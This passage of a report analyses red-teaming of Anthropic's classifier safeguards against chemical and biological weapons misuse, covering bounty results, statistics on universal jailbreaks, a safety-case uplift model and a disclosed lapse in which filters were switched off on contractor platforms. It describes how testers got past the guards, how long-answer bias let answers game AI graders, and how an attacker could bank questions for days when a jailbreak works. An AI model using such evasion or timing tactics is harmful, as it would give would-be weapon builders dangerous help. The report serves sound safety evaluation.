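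The largest published test of an early version of Anthropic's guards shows what the third step involves. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a programme run through HackerOne, which organises rewards for people who find security flaws. They received 800 applications and invited 405 people, choosing them for their experience, available time and ethical judgement. The group included university professors, professional red-teamers and motivated newcomers. About 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and the guards blocked at least three.

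The red-teamers were mostly people skilled at attacking models, not the weapons specialists Anthropic had called for in 2023, so they may have missed answers that looked harmless but were useful.

Testers also need a reason to keep trying. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of ten questions the method got the model to answer. They paid out $95,000 in total, or about $20 an hour by their central estimate of the time people spent. A later Anthropic programme offered between $1,500 and $26,000. The company calculated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours to earn the top reward would make $520 an hour, but testers cannot know beforehand that they will succeed. Anthropic recognised that the programme would be less effective if others would pay more for universal jailbreaks, and planned to look for black markets in them.

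The questions should resemble those an attacker would need answered, but a developer cannot safely give hundreds of strangers a list of the most dangerous ones. Sharma and colleagues therefore used ten questions that were not hazardous in themselves, all about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest, so a developer could make its safeguards look much better or worse by changing the list.

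Requiring one method to answer all the questions reflects the assumption that an attacker needs help with many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten separate steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation to illustrate how much the guards might reduce uplift. It probably overstates the reduction, since an attacker can retry a failed question or find some answers in a textbook.

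To grade an attacker's answer, the team first collected a helpful-only model's answers to the same question. A language model turned these into a checklist of important details, and another compared the attacker's answer with the list. The answer passed if it scored at least half the helpful-only model's average. Without this comparison, a tester could not tell whether a poor answer resulted from the safeguards or from the model's limited knowledge of the subject.

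Automatic marking also has faults. Some of the highest-scoring testers gained marks by getting very long answers that happened to include many checklist items. In November 2026, Business Standard reported that Anthropic had warned of the same bias toward long answers in AI graders, which can also miss harmful information or accept an answer because it includes a warning. Anthropic recommended testing whole conversations and failing a model if it gave an inappropriate answer at any point, because a model may refuse a request at first and answer it several messages later.

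Finally, testers need to attack the system that customers will use. One report to Sharma and colleagues at first appeared to describe a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let some text reach users after a guard had flagged it. A test of the guards alone would have missed this error, but an attacker could still have exploited it.

### Three thousand hours and no universal jailbreak

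None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of the helpful-only model's answers. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at that standard. When Sharma and colleagues required the same detail as the helpful-only model, no report had answers to more than five questions, and the best tester had answers to six across all of their reports.

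The test made attacks easier in some ways. Sharma and colleagues explained to testers how the system worked and, for most of the programme, told them which answers had passed and let them try again. A real attacker without scientific training could not easily tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. But testers could collect the reward once they reached half the detail, so they had little reason to look for anything better.

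The published total of more than 3,000 hours is cautious. Sharma and colleagues' central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They counted the blocks of time in which each person used the system, then calibrated the result against testers' survey reports. They acknowledge that testers may have overstated their hours.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too high a rate for a commercial product. A system that refused everything would pass any red-team test, so readers can learn little from a pass unless the developer also reports how often the system refuses legitimate users.

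Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical system to guard against questions about chemical weapons. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without guards, and it increased refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. But the 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the prototype, so they provide only indirect evidence about the practical version.

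In another comparison, they ran a random tenth of the requests from the human programme against several versions of the model. The helpful-only model produced a passing answer to only about 16% of these requests, probably because testers had often changed the meaning of a question while trying to disguise it. With both guards, the success rate was 0.5%. The guards therefore reduced it by about 97%, not the 99.5% that the second figure alone might suggest. Refusal training alone reduced the success rate only from 16% to 14%.

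### Four people who got through

Anthropic's next large test was a public challenge, using guards trained to block questions about chemical weapons. Participants had to get past the guards on eight questions and received feedback from the grader. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, four succeeded on all eight. Anthropic estimated that these four spent at least 33 hours each, and 50 hours on average.

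Even these methods did not work immediately on every question. The testers needed at least 40 rounds of feedback to answer the sixth question and, after answering seven, at least three hours of active work to answer the last. An attacker without a grader would probably have taken longer or given up with a wrong answer.

The 50-hour average for finding a universal jailbreak leaves out everyone who failed, so it is closer to the time needed by people who turned out to be good at the task. Suppose, as an invented example, that the 339 people spent an average of ten hours each. Together they would have spent 3,390 hours to find four methods, or about 850 hours per method.

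Anthropic also compared the successful answers with the unguarded model's, using the number of checklist points each earned.

| Question | Pass mark | Average score through a jailbreak | Average score of the helpful-only model | Jailbreak score as a share of the helpful-only score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 62% |
| 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 109% |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 70% |
| 4 | 6 | 6.2 | 8.25 | 75% |
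| 5 | 5 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 59% |
| 6 | 4 | 6.0 | 9.6 | 63% |
| 7 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 65% |
| 8 | 5 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 69% |

Anthropic described the helpful-only scores as consistently much higher, but on question 2 the jailbroken answers had a higher average. The difference probably comes from how the answers were selected, not from a jailbreak improving the model. The jailbreak average includes only answers that reached the pass mark of 4, while the helpful-only average has no minimum score. The helpful-only average was only 4.4, so an average of answers scoring 4 or more could easily exceed it.

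The other rows are weaker evidence of damage to the model than they appear. On six of the eight questions, the jailbroken average is within 0.2 points of the pass mark, because testers moved on as soon as they passed. Anthropic acknowledged that this probably explained much of the gap. Someone who kept going might have obtained nearly everything the unguarded model could offer.

Better evidence comes from a small experiment in which Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. It divided them into three equal groups. One had only the internet, another also had a helpful-only model, and the third had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's working jailbreak for them. The third group did about as well as the first and significantly worse than the second, even though it had an extra day because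 of technical problems at the start.

In that experiment, getting past the safeguards was not enough to get useful help. But each group had only eight people, so the experiment could not rule out a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that others would do as much damage.

Later tests support that warning. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how two other attacks affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Since the loss varied so much between two attacks, somebody could probably find one with a smaller loss.

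### What the automated scores covered

Before activating ASL-3 in May 2025, Anthropic ran automated tests on guards it was considering for release. Some tests checked whether the guards recognised dangerous subjects when nobody was trying to hide them (coverage), and others checked how well the guards resisted known jailbreaks (robustness).

| Test | Blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public question set that stands in for dangerous knowledge | 64.6% |
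| The Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% |
| Requests from Anthropic's own biology uplift trial | 100% |
| 25 harmful biology questions, disguised by known methods (10,000 examples) | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks from earlier testing by outsiders | 98.3% |

The lower coverage scores are not necessarily bad. The two public sets deliberately leave out the most hazardous questions, so Anthropic did not expect to block everything in them. A guard that blocked 100% of the Virology Capabilities Test would also block many questions that working virologists ask. The 100% score on Anthropic's own trial is more relevant because its participants were planning a simulated attack.

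On the last test in the table, the guards that had withstood thousands of hours of human attack scored 93.1%, meaning they let through 6.9% of the attacks. The new guards let through 1.7%, about a quarter as many. The comparison was useful because the new guards were smaller and Anthropic wanted them to refuse fewer legitimate requests, and either change could have weakened them.

A fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to a new defence the way a person can by learning from each refusal. Even without learning, someone who makes 231 independent attempts, each with a 0.3% chance of success, has an even chance of succeeding at least once. That person still needs the answer to be good and the method to work on other questions.

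As the release approached, Anthropic's bounty programme and other tests were still revealing methods that could extract relevant information. In most cases, the information was much worse than an unguarded model would have provided, but this varied. Anthropic said it had effective fixes for the weaknesses and concluded that its safeguards met the 2025 standard. A 24-person experiment with one jailbreak could not show that none of the information world-class experts obtained was good enough to significantly enable a catastrophe, as the 2023 condition would have required.

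### Testing in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues published much more detailed results in January 2026. They tested four generations of guards with eight questions and the same half-detail standard. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions, and as universal if it got answers to all eight.

| Guards | Testers' requests | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary requests refused |
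|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average | 0.073% |
| One guard that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours | 0.038% |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% |

The production version guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, and testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it. Finding its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours. Unlike the 2025 prototype, it was practical to sell, because it would refuse only about 0.05% of ordinary requests, compared with about 44% for the prototype.

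Vulnerabilities per request fell steadily, so the production version is probably stronger than the oldest guards, but these results cannot establish that it is stronger than the version just before it. If it were only as strong as the previous generation, testers should have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 requests, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were only as strong as the two-stage version, that chance would have been nearly 50%. The guards also protected different models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards partway through the series.

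The two-stage version matters more for deciding what a pass means. Testers in the bounty programme sent it 569,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert red-teamers outside the programme then found several, using automated tools and substantial effort. Whether a developer recorded a pass or a failure for the same product would therefore have depended on whether it relied on the bounty alone or invited the experts.

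Government testers at the UK institute and its American counterpart have also red-teamed versions of the safeguards for Anthropic, as has FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. Government testers help because they may know more about realistic threats than a company does, and they do not lose sales if a product fails.

### What it means to find nothing

If testers find no universal jailbreak, one may still exist. Statistics can put an upper limit on how often such attackers would find one, provided that they have a constant chance of success in every hour and that each hour is independent of the others. If they find λ jailbreaks per hour on average, the chance of finding none in T hours is

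P(none) = e^(−λT)

To get a limit with 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for λ:

λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

If the true rate were higher than this, testers would have had less than a 5% chance of finding nothing. For 3,000 hours, the limit is 3 ÷ 3,000, or one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. So even after this large test found nothing, the result is compatible with attackers finding ten universal jailbreaks in 10,000 hours. (It doesn't predict ten. The true number could be far lower, or zero.)

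The limit depends heavily on the hours.

| Test with no universal jailbreak | Hours | Upper limit per 10,000 attacker hours |
|---|---|---|
| A team that works for 60 hours | 60 | 500 |
| The production guards of 2026 | 1,736 | 17 |
| The 2025 prototype, at its rounded minimum | 3,000 | 10 |
| The 2025 prototype, at the central estimate | 4,720 | 6.4 |
| A test large enough for a limit of one | 30,000 | 1 |

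The 60-hour row reflects one reading of the "many dozens of hours" in Anthropic's 2023 condition. If testers found one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours on average, a 60-hour test would have only about a 6% chance of finding one. An hour from a world-class specialist is surely worth more than an hour from an average bounty hunter, but it would have to be worth 50 times as much for 60 hours to match 3,000 hours of ordinary testing.

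The production safeguards have a weaker limit than the prototype because people attacked them for less time, not because they did worse. To reach a limit of one successful attack per 10,000 hours, 100 testers would have to work full time for seven or eight weeks without success. They would also have to start again if the developer changed the safeguards enough that the old result no longer applied.

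Whether testers find anything also depends on what they are looking for. They found no universal jailbreak in the production guards, but they found one high-risk vulnerability. For one success, the same method gives an upper limit of about 4.7 ÷ T, or 27 high-risk vulnerabilities per 10,000 hours. That figure is more relevant if an attacker needs answers to only six questions.

The assumption of a constant chance per hour is false when people learn. In the public challenge, everyone who answered all eight questions took at least 33 hours. In the earlier test, 183 active people spent 4,720 hours, an average of about 26 each. Some must have spent much longer, and the two systems were different, but many testers may have stopped before they had learned enough to succeed. The formula gives the same limit for 150 people who each work for 20 hours as for 30 people who each work for 100, even though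 the first group would have no chance if success takes at least 33 hours of learning.

The limit applies only to attackers who resemble the testers. The experts who defeated the two-stage guards were more skilled than the bounty hunters and had automated tools. More capable AI models may give ordinary attackers similar tools, which would raise the rate even if the safeguards stayed the same.

Defenders can also learn from past attacks. Anthropic took about 16,000 requests from the earlier red-teaming programme and trained new guards on variations of attacks from the first half. On the second half, the success rate of attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but wrong refusals on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and testing another hour or two, although deploying the new guards could take days. Anthropic also expected some future attacks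 to need entirely new defences, which could take months.

The calculation is least reliable when attackers share what they find. Suppose ten groups each spend 100 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, and the true rate is one per 1,000 hours. If they work separately, each group has about a 10% chance of getting one. If they share, each has a 63% chance, because any group's success gives the jailbreak to all of them. A method posted on a public website would also reach people who had spent no time looking. The harm then depends on how soon anyone finds a working method and how long it keeps working. Red-teaming before release helps to estimate only the first.

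## From red-team results to a judgement that release is safe enough

In Anthropic's public challenge, the four people who found a universal jailbreak needed 50 hours each on average. This figure alone is not enough to estimate the risk. Fifty hours would deter somebody who gives up after a weekend, but it is a small part of a year-long project. The risk also depends on how long the jailbreak keeps working, how many people are trying to build a weapon, how much the answers help them and how many people would die if they succeeded.

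Red-teaming rarely supplies this information. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, and for seldom measuring what the same people could have done with ordinary tools such as web search. Developers also have no common scale for the failures they find. When Anthropic proposed a scale for its cyber safeguards in 2026, it noted that no agreed framework existed for describing how severe a jailbreak is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that finding nothing does not mean the risk is low.

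### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below a stated level in a stated use. The developer starts with a broad claim about risk and breaks it into narrower claims until it can support each one with a test or an expert's judgement. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes this as a problem of combining evidence, because a statistical analysis can show how much weight one red-team exercise deserves, but the developer still has to decide whether all the evidence together justifies release.

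Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, the argument that it is safe enough to release has to rest on its safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for an imaginary developer. It follows the UK AI Security Institute's five steps for evaluating safeguards and adds a way of converting red-team results into expected harm.

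The argument covers only novices who have little or no relevant experience, have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt. It therefore does not cover a state programme, a well-funded team or anyone who can do great damage in two weeks or less.

### What the red team measures

Specialists first write harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to know. Red-teamers try to get answers through the safeguards, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). Plotting each tester's progress against time spent gives a safeguard evasion cost curve. One tester might have five answers after 20 hours and 40 after 50 hours, because a method found late works on many requests. Another might never get past five. The curves show this partial success, which a count of universal jailbreaks leaves out.

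Clymer and colleagues design the test so that errors tend to make the safeguards look weaker than they are. Testers can attempt the requests in any order and start with the easiest, whereas a real attacker needs the answers in a particular order to do the work. Testers can use anything a novice could, including other AI models and jailbreaks sold on black markets. They earn more if they succeed. They own no shares in the developer, because a shareholder would gain from a test that found nothing.

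The developer tests account bans separately, because repeatedly banning its testers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results erratic. When it would have banned a tester, it tells them and adds time to their score. Another team finds out how much time to add by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team could not try.

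The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the longest test. This extrapolation can easily be wrong. If testers got 20 answers in 40 hours, the next 160 might take another 320 hours, or almost no time if somebody finds a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing continuously rather than relying on a long extrapolation.

### From hours to expected harm

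Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model to work out whether the delay is long enough to matter. Experts estimate a time-cost curve, which gives an attacker's chance of success after a certain amount of work. They estimate one curve for attackers without the model and another for attackers with the unguarded model. They also estimate how long attackers are willing to keep going. The average chance that an attempt succeeds is then

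P = ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work and f(t) is the distribution of the number of days that attackers put in. The harm the guarded model adds each year is

U = a × D × (P_guarded − P_none)

where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a successful one.

The red team's results enter through P_guarded. If an attacker can make use of Q answers a day, getting r answers from an unguarded model takes r/Q days. With safeguards, the attacker also spends E(r) days evading them, so

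p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The safeguards make an attacker take longer to reach the same chance of success, so they reduce risk only because some attackers give up before then.

An invented example shows the effect. An attack requires 180 answers, and the attacker can use three per eight-hour working day, so the work takes 60 days with an unguarded model, compared with 300 days without any model. An attacker who finishes has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one who stops early has none.

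| Situation | Days needed | Attempts that last that long | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Share of the model's increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 300 | 5% | 0.10% | |
| Unguarded model | 60 | 25% | 0.50% | 0% |
| One 50-hour jailbreak that keeps working | 66 | 23% | 0.46% | 10% |
| Two hours of evasion for each answer | 105 | 15% | 0.30% | 50% |
| Eight hours of evasion for each answer | 240 | 7% | 0.14% | 90% |

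With 100 attempts a year, one would succeed on average every ten years without the model and every two years with the unguarded version. Safeguards that remove 90% of the increase would reduce this to about one success every seven years, and safeguards that remove 50% would reduce it to about one every three years. If each success kills 10,000 people, the model adds 400 expected deaths a year with the stronger safeguards and 2,000 with the weaker ones. A developer with a threshold of 500 added expected deaths a year could release it only with the stronger safeguards.

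The 50-hour row shows why the time needed to find a jailbreak is such a poor summary of risk. An attacker who finds one lasting method loses only about six days, so the safeguards remove just a tenth of the increase. If the developer's fixes forced the attacker to find a new 50-hour method seven times, the delay would grow to about 44 days and the safeguards would remove about half. Removing 90% would take about 29 new methods, or one for every two days of useful work. (This assumes that a novice could find such a method at all. Most people in the challenge could not, which makes the safeguards stronger than the row suggests, unless somebody who can do it shares the result.)

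### The inputs nobody can measure

The red team can measure only one of the inputs to this calculation. The results below come from changing one input at a time in the example, starting from the stronger safeguards and 400 added deaths.

| Input | Starting value | Possible range | Added deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 100 | 10 to 1,000 | 40 to 4,000 |
| Deaths per success | 10,000 | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 40 to 40,000 |
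| Chance of success with the unguarded model | 0.5% | 0.2% to 1% | 100 to 900 |
| Share of the increase that safeguards remove | 90% | 50% to 99% | 40 to 2,000 |

The ranges are invented too, but the ranking of the inputs by effect is probably realistic. The number of deaths has the largest effect because it is the least certain input, and the number of attempts comes next. With only ten attempts a year, the weaker safeguards would leave 200 added deaths, fewer than the stronger safeguards would leave with 100 attempts. The developer might therefore improve its safeguards fivefold and still be wrong about whether the risk is acceptable.

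Developers have some evidence of attempted misuse. Anthropic (2026) includes biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But a developer can count only the attempts it catches on its own service.

Comparing the new model with an older one avoids much of this uncertainty. Clymer and colleagues want safeguards to reduce a dangerous model's risk to that of a less capable model without safeguards. If both models would face the same attackers, the number of attempts and the deaths per success are the same for both and don't affect which is riskier. Suppose society had accepted an earlier model without safeguards that raised the chance of success from 0.10% to 0.15%. The new model would pass with the stronger safeguards, at 0.14%, and fail with the weaker ones, at 0.30%, whether there are ten attempts a year or a thousand. But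 this method relies on an earlier judgement that the older model's risk was acceptable, and that judgement may have been a guess.

### A month to put things right

Safeguards that pass testing before release may fail afterwards, when far more people attack them. Clymer and colleagues therefore add three requirements to their calculation. The developer must not release a model whose estimated risk is above the threshold. It must keep red-teaming after release, with testers who have months to work and can look for jailbreaks wherever attackers would. If the forecast risk exceeds the threshold, the developer must correct the problem within a month by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the model.

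To check whether a month is short enough, they simulate the release of a universal jailbreak that immediately makes the guarded model as helpful to attackers as the unguarded one. Risk rises gradually, because the attackers are at different stages of their projects and still have work to do. In the published run, the yearly risk takes about three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that acts within one month would be in time.

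The three-month figure comes from example settings, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change the number or timing of attempts. That seems optimistic for a jailbreak that makes the news, since people who had dismissed the idea as too difficult might now try, and people already planning an attempt might hurry.

The limit makes much less sense for attacks that need little time. Clymer and colleagues leave these as an open problem, and say their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests are enough for significant harm. Cyberattacks are the obvious example, because a model that finds and exploits a serious flaw in one session may have done its part of the damage before the developer notices the jailbreak.

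### The claims that carry the argument

The calculation supports the top-level claim, that the model does not add more than the permitted risk, only if a number of narrower claims are true:

- The model can add this much risk only by helping novices along the route that the specialists studied.
- The test requests represent what attackers on that route would ask.
- The safeguards under test are no stronger than the ones in the product.
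- The red-teamers are more competent on average than novice attackers, with comparable resources and good reasons to try.
- The model behaves in the test as it does in ordinary use.
- The uplift model overstates the risk if it is wrong, including the risk in the month after a sudden failure.
- The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the model is on sale.

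The claim about red-teamers is fairly easy to support, because the developer can hire people with a record of defeating safeguards and pay them well. The weakest claim is that the uplift model errs on the side of caution. Clymer and colleagues support it only with expert assessment, and experts have little evidence to work from. Experts and forecasters had expected access to models to more than double novices' success in Active Site's wet-lab trial, but the trial found no clear difference. Overestimating uplift would have been the safer mistake here, but experts could underestimate it next time.

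Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their risk model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that an AI model affects risk only by saving the attacker time. An AI model might also save money, replace an accomplice who would have talked to the police, or prevent a mistake that the attacker could not have fixed with more time. The developer can allow for this by assuming a larger benefit, but such allowances multiply. Setting each of five inputs three times too high would make the risk estimate 243 times too high, and almost no useful AI model could pass. Clymer and colleagues warn that overcautious evaluations would be "crying wolf". They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, though they think it is generally more helpful than having none.

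That seems right if the developer uses the calculation to find out which assumptions matter. A single figure for expected deaths would be more precise than the evidence supports.

### The argument for releasing Claude Opus 4

Anthropic did not use numbers in this way when it explained in May 2025 why its ASL-3 safeguards were good enough. It said that nobody could yet make confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophic harm through this route. It argued that the safeguards put significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, which is what it understood its policy to require. When Anthropic wrote that policy, almost anyone could use a universal jailbreak on an AI model, and Anthropic wanted to end that.

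The policy set seven criteria. Anthropic had to:

1. map the threats well enough;
2. build several layers of defence;
3. show by red-teaming that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently;
4. find and fix breaches promptly;
5. state in advance what evidence would show that the risk was still acceptable;
6. provide equivalent protection when it gave trusted users a less restricted version;
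7. meet the same standards when another company hosted the model.

Its report gives evidence for most of these, but the company kept private the details of its threat models and all of its findings about other companies' systems. The rest of the argument depends on whether the company chose the most likely paths correctly, which outsiders could not check.

Anthropic then considered seven ways in which an attacker might get lasting help from the model.

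| Route | Why Anthropic thought the risk was low or unlikely |
|---|---|
| Using a universal jailbreak that anyone can find online | Such jailbreaks would be rare, soon fixed and usually harmful to the quality of the answers |
| Finding a private universal jailbreak | The attacker would have to find it well before all the bounty hunters and other testers |
| Getting one from somebody else, for example on a black market | The seller would have to keep it from everyone who might report it, and the purchase itself might expose the buyer |
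| Posing as a trusted user or stealing a trusted user's access | Anthropic vets these users, monitors them and looks for leaked credentials |
| Stealing the model's weights | Security controls would stop the vast majority of attackers |
| Using a stolen copy that somebody else has made available | The thief would have to distribute it without Anthropic finding out and having it shut down |
| Asking questions that look harmless | The classifier guards are designed to catch this too |

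Anthropic regarded the public jailbreak as the most important of these and gave a number for it. It expected highly effective, public universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The report does not derive this figure, but if an average fix takes five days, meeting it requires that new public jailbreaks appear no more than once every 25 to 50 days. Anthropic expected simple fixes to take one to ten days, but a single jailbreak that needed an entirely new defence and stayed open for 60 days would use up the whole allowance for 300 to 600 days.

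The table's last row is now harder to defend when the attackers are skilled. In a 2026 post about its biology safeguards, Anthropic wrote that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The 2025 argument was about people with basic scientific training, who may be worse at disguising such tasks, but the concession matters for a model that could help an expert team.

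Anthropic also planned for its argument to become outdated. If it learned of a change that could materially weaken the case, its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, would investigate and take appropriate action within 30 days. That is close to the month in Clymer and colleagues' example, but their developer has to restrict access if nothing else keeps the risk below the threshold. Anthropic called its list of possible responses illustrations rather than commitments, and it had no numerical threshold that would force a decision.

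### An attacker who saves up questions

Anthropic expected its model to be open to attack as often as one day in five, and found this tolerable because it assumed that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. Somebody who needs help every day would have no working jailbreak most of the time. But an attacker could save up questions and ask them all on the next day that a jailbreak works.

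An attacker who could list every question in advance would lose very little time. If each day independently has a one in ten chance of being open, the attacker waits nine days on average and has a 96% chance of at least one open day within 30 days. At one in five, the average wait is four days.

The number of separate rounds of questions slows this attacker down. The attacker often can't save up questions in advance, because the next one depends on how the last experiment turned out. The results below apply a nine-day wait to the earlier example, in which the work takes 60 days with an unguarded model.

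| Separate rounds of questions | Average total delay | Days needed | Share of the model's increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 days | 69 | 15% |
| 5 | 45 days | 105 | 50% |
| 20 | 180 days | 240 | 90% |

The same safeguards, open to attack equally often, are therefore strong against an attacker who needs constant troubleshooting and weak against one who mainly needs a good plan. (In practice the open days would come in runs, because each jailbreak takes time to fix. The attacker would wait longer for a run to start, but could then ask follow-up questions for several days.)

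Clymer and colleagues' model has the same weakness. They assume that novices want a fixed number of answers each day and would gain little from more. A developer can allow for an attacker who asks everything at once by setting this number high enough, but then a month is too long to leave a universal jailbreak unfixed.

The trials with novices suggest that planning help matters. A model without safeguards greatly improved people's plans in Anthropic's trials, and about half of the participants who requested materials for Active Site's DNA task made wrong choices that a good model could have corrected in one session. But neither result shows that a short session would be enough for a novice to complete the whole project. Most of those who chose correctly still failed in the lab, where they might have needed repeated advice.

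Anthropic itself acknowledged that non-experts might use the model briefly to make a plan and then carry it out without further help. It said it was not confident how likely this was, but thought sustained advice was far more likely to help someone with weeks or months to spend. It therefore "provisionally excluded" short interactions from its main analysis. It believed the safeguards would still reduce this risk, since the guards are also meant to block single dangerous questions, but said it was harder to be sure.

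Anthropic also conceded that it often could not tell whether a jailbreak had damaged the model's answers badly or only slightly, and it wanted more research on how jailbreaks affect uplift. It acknowledged that its guards gave less protection against weapons they were not built for. If its output guards stopped working and the model answered harmful questions, Anthropic said it would treat this as somewhat worse than a public jailbreak, though it expected such failures to be rare.

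### The "strong argument" standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) replaces the seven criteria with a standard it recommends to the whole industry. Developers should make a "strong argument" that neither use of their products nor theft of their model weights will make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. For CB-1, the argument has to cover individuals and relatively small teams. For CB-2, it also has to cover well-resourced attackers, which will probably require much better security.

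The new standard is closer to a safety case because it concerns what the safeguards achieve, and a developer can meet it with methods nobody had thought of when the policy was written. But the policy does not define "strong" or set a number for "significantly". Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

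Until then, the company makes its case in Risk Reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months. In each report, it assesses the remaining risk from each threat and has to say whether it has crossed the threshold and, where relevant, whether it believes it meets the recommended standard. A new model does not automatically get a new report, but Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.

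The first of these, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February. It rates the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The safeguards it lists are mostly those of May 2025. It rates the risk from novel weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic concluded that it could justify continuing to develop and release its models, because the risks were low and its position as a leading developer let it do other useful work.

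Six months later, Anthropic had to correct the first rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the company's disclosure, in its August report, that its safeguards against biological weapons had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Anthropic thought an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

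None of the seven routes that Anthropic considered in 2025 included this failure. The attacker would not have needed a jailbreak, a stolen password or a trusted customer's exemption. Of the claims in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the false one here was that the safeguards would stay in place. They had supported it with the developer's own commitments and the observation that no outsider seemed likely to be both able and motivated to remove the safeguards. In this case, the developer itself had switched them off and did not notice for eleven months.

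To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This is reasonable evidence, but it depends on how reliably Sonnet 5 recognises a disguised request, and the point about short conversations again assumes that attackers need sustained help.

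The effect on overall risk depends on how many attackers found the gap. In the invented example with 100 attempts a year and the stronger safeguards, one attacker with a contractor's access would raise the added deaths from 400 to 436. Ten such attackers would raise them to 760, above the threshold of 500. Since Anthropic found no misuse, the lower figure is more plausible, and even that may be too high.

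The gap matters more as evidence of a weakness in the February argument. Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk at all, and it now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. It has revised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. A developer can test its safeguards for thousands of hours and still be wrong about which conversations they cover, so a strong argument needs evidence that the safeguards are running everywhere, such as regular checks with harmless test messages on every route to the model.

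The August report also bears on the CB-2 verdict. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said that its models may give the relevant attackers significant uplift towards novel weapons but cannot replace scarce experts, which a model must be able to do to cross the revised threshold. The same models might well have crossed the earlier threshold, which covered a model that could "significantly help" such attackers. Because of the new wording, Anthropic did not yet have to show that it met the stricter standard for CB-2.

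Changes like this are why some readers think the standard requires too much trust. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company judges its own argument and can rewrite the policy at any time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August report, thezvi credits Anthropic with revealing alarming facts it could have kept quiet, but complains that it concedes several objections without changing its conclusions.

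METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined one of these arguments, the February case that the risk from models automating research was very low. The reviewers, who had access to some unpublished material, concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. They did not review the sections on weapons, and no outside reviewer seems to have published a comparable verdict on those.

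## Safety research that must be finished first

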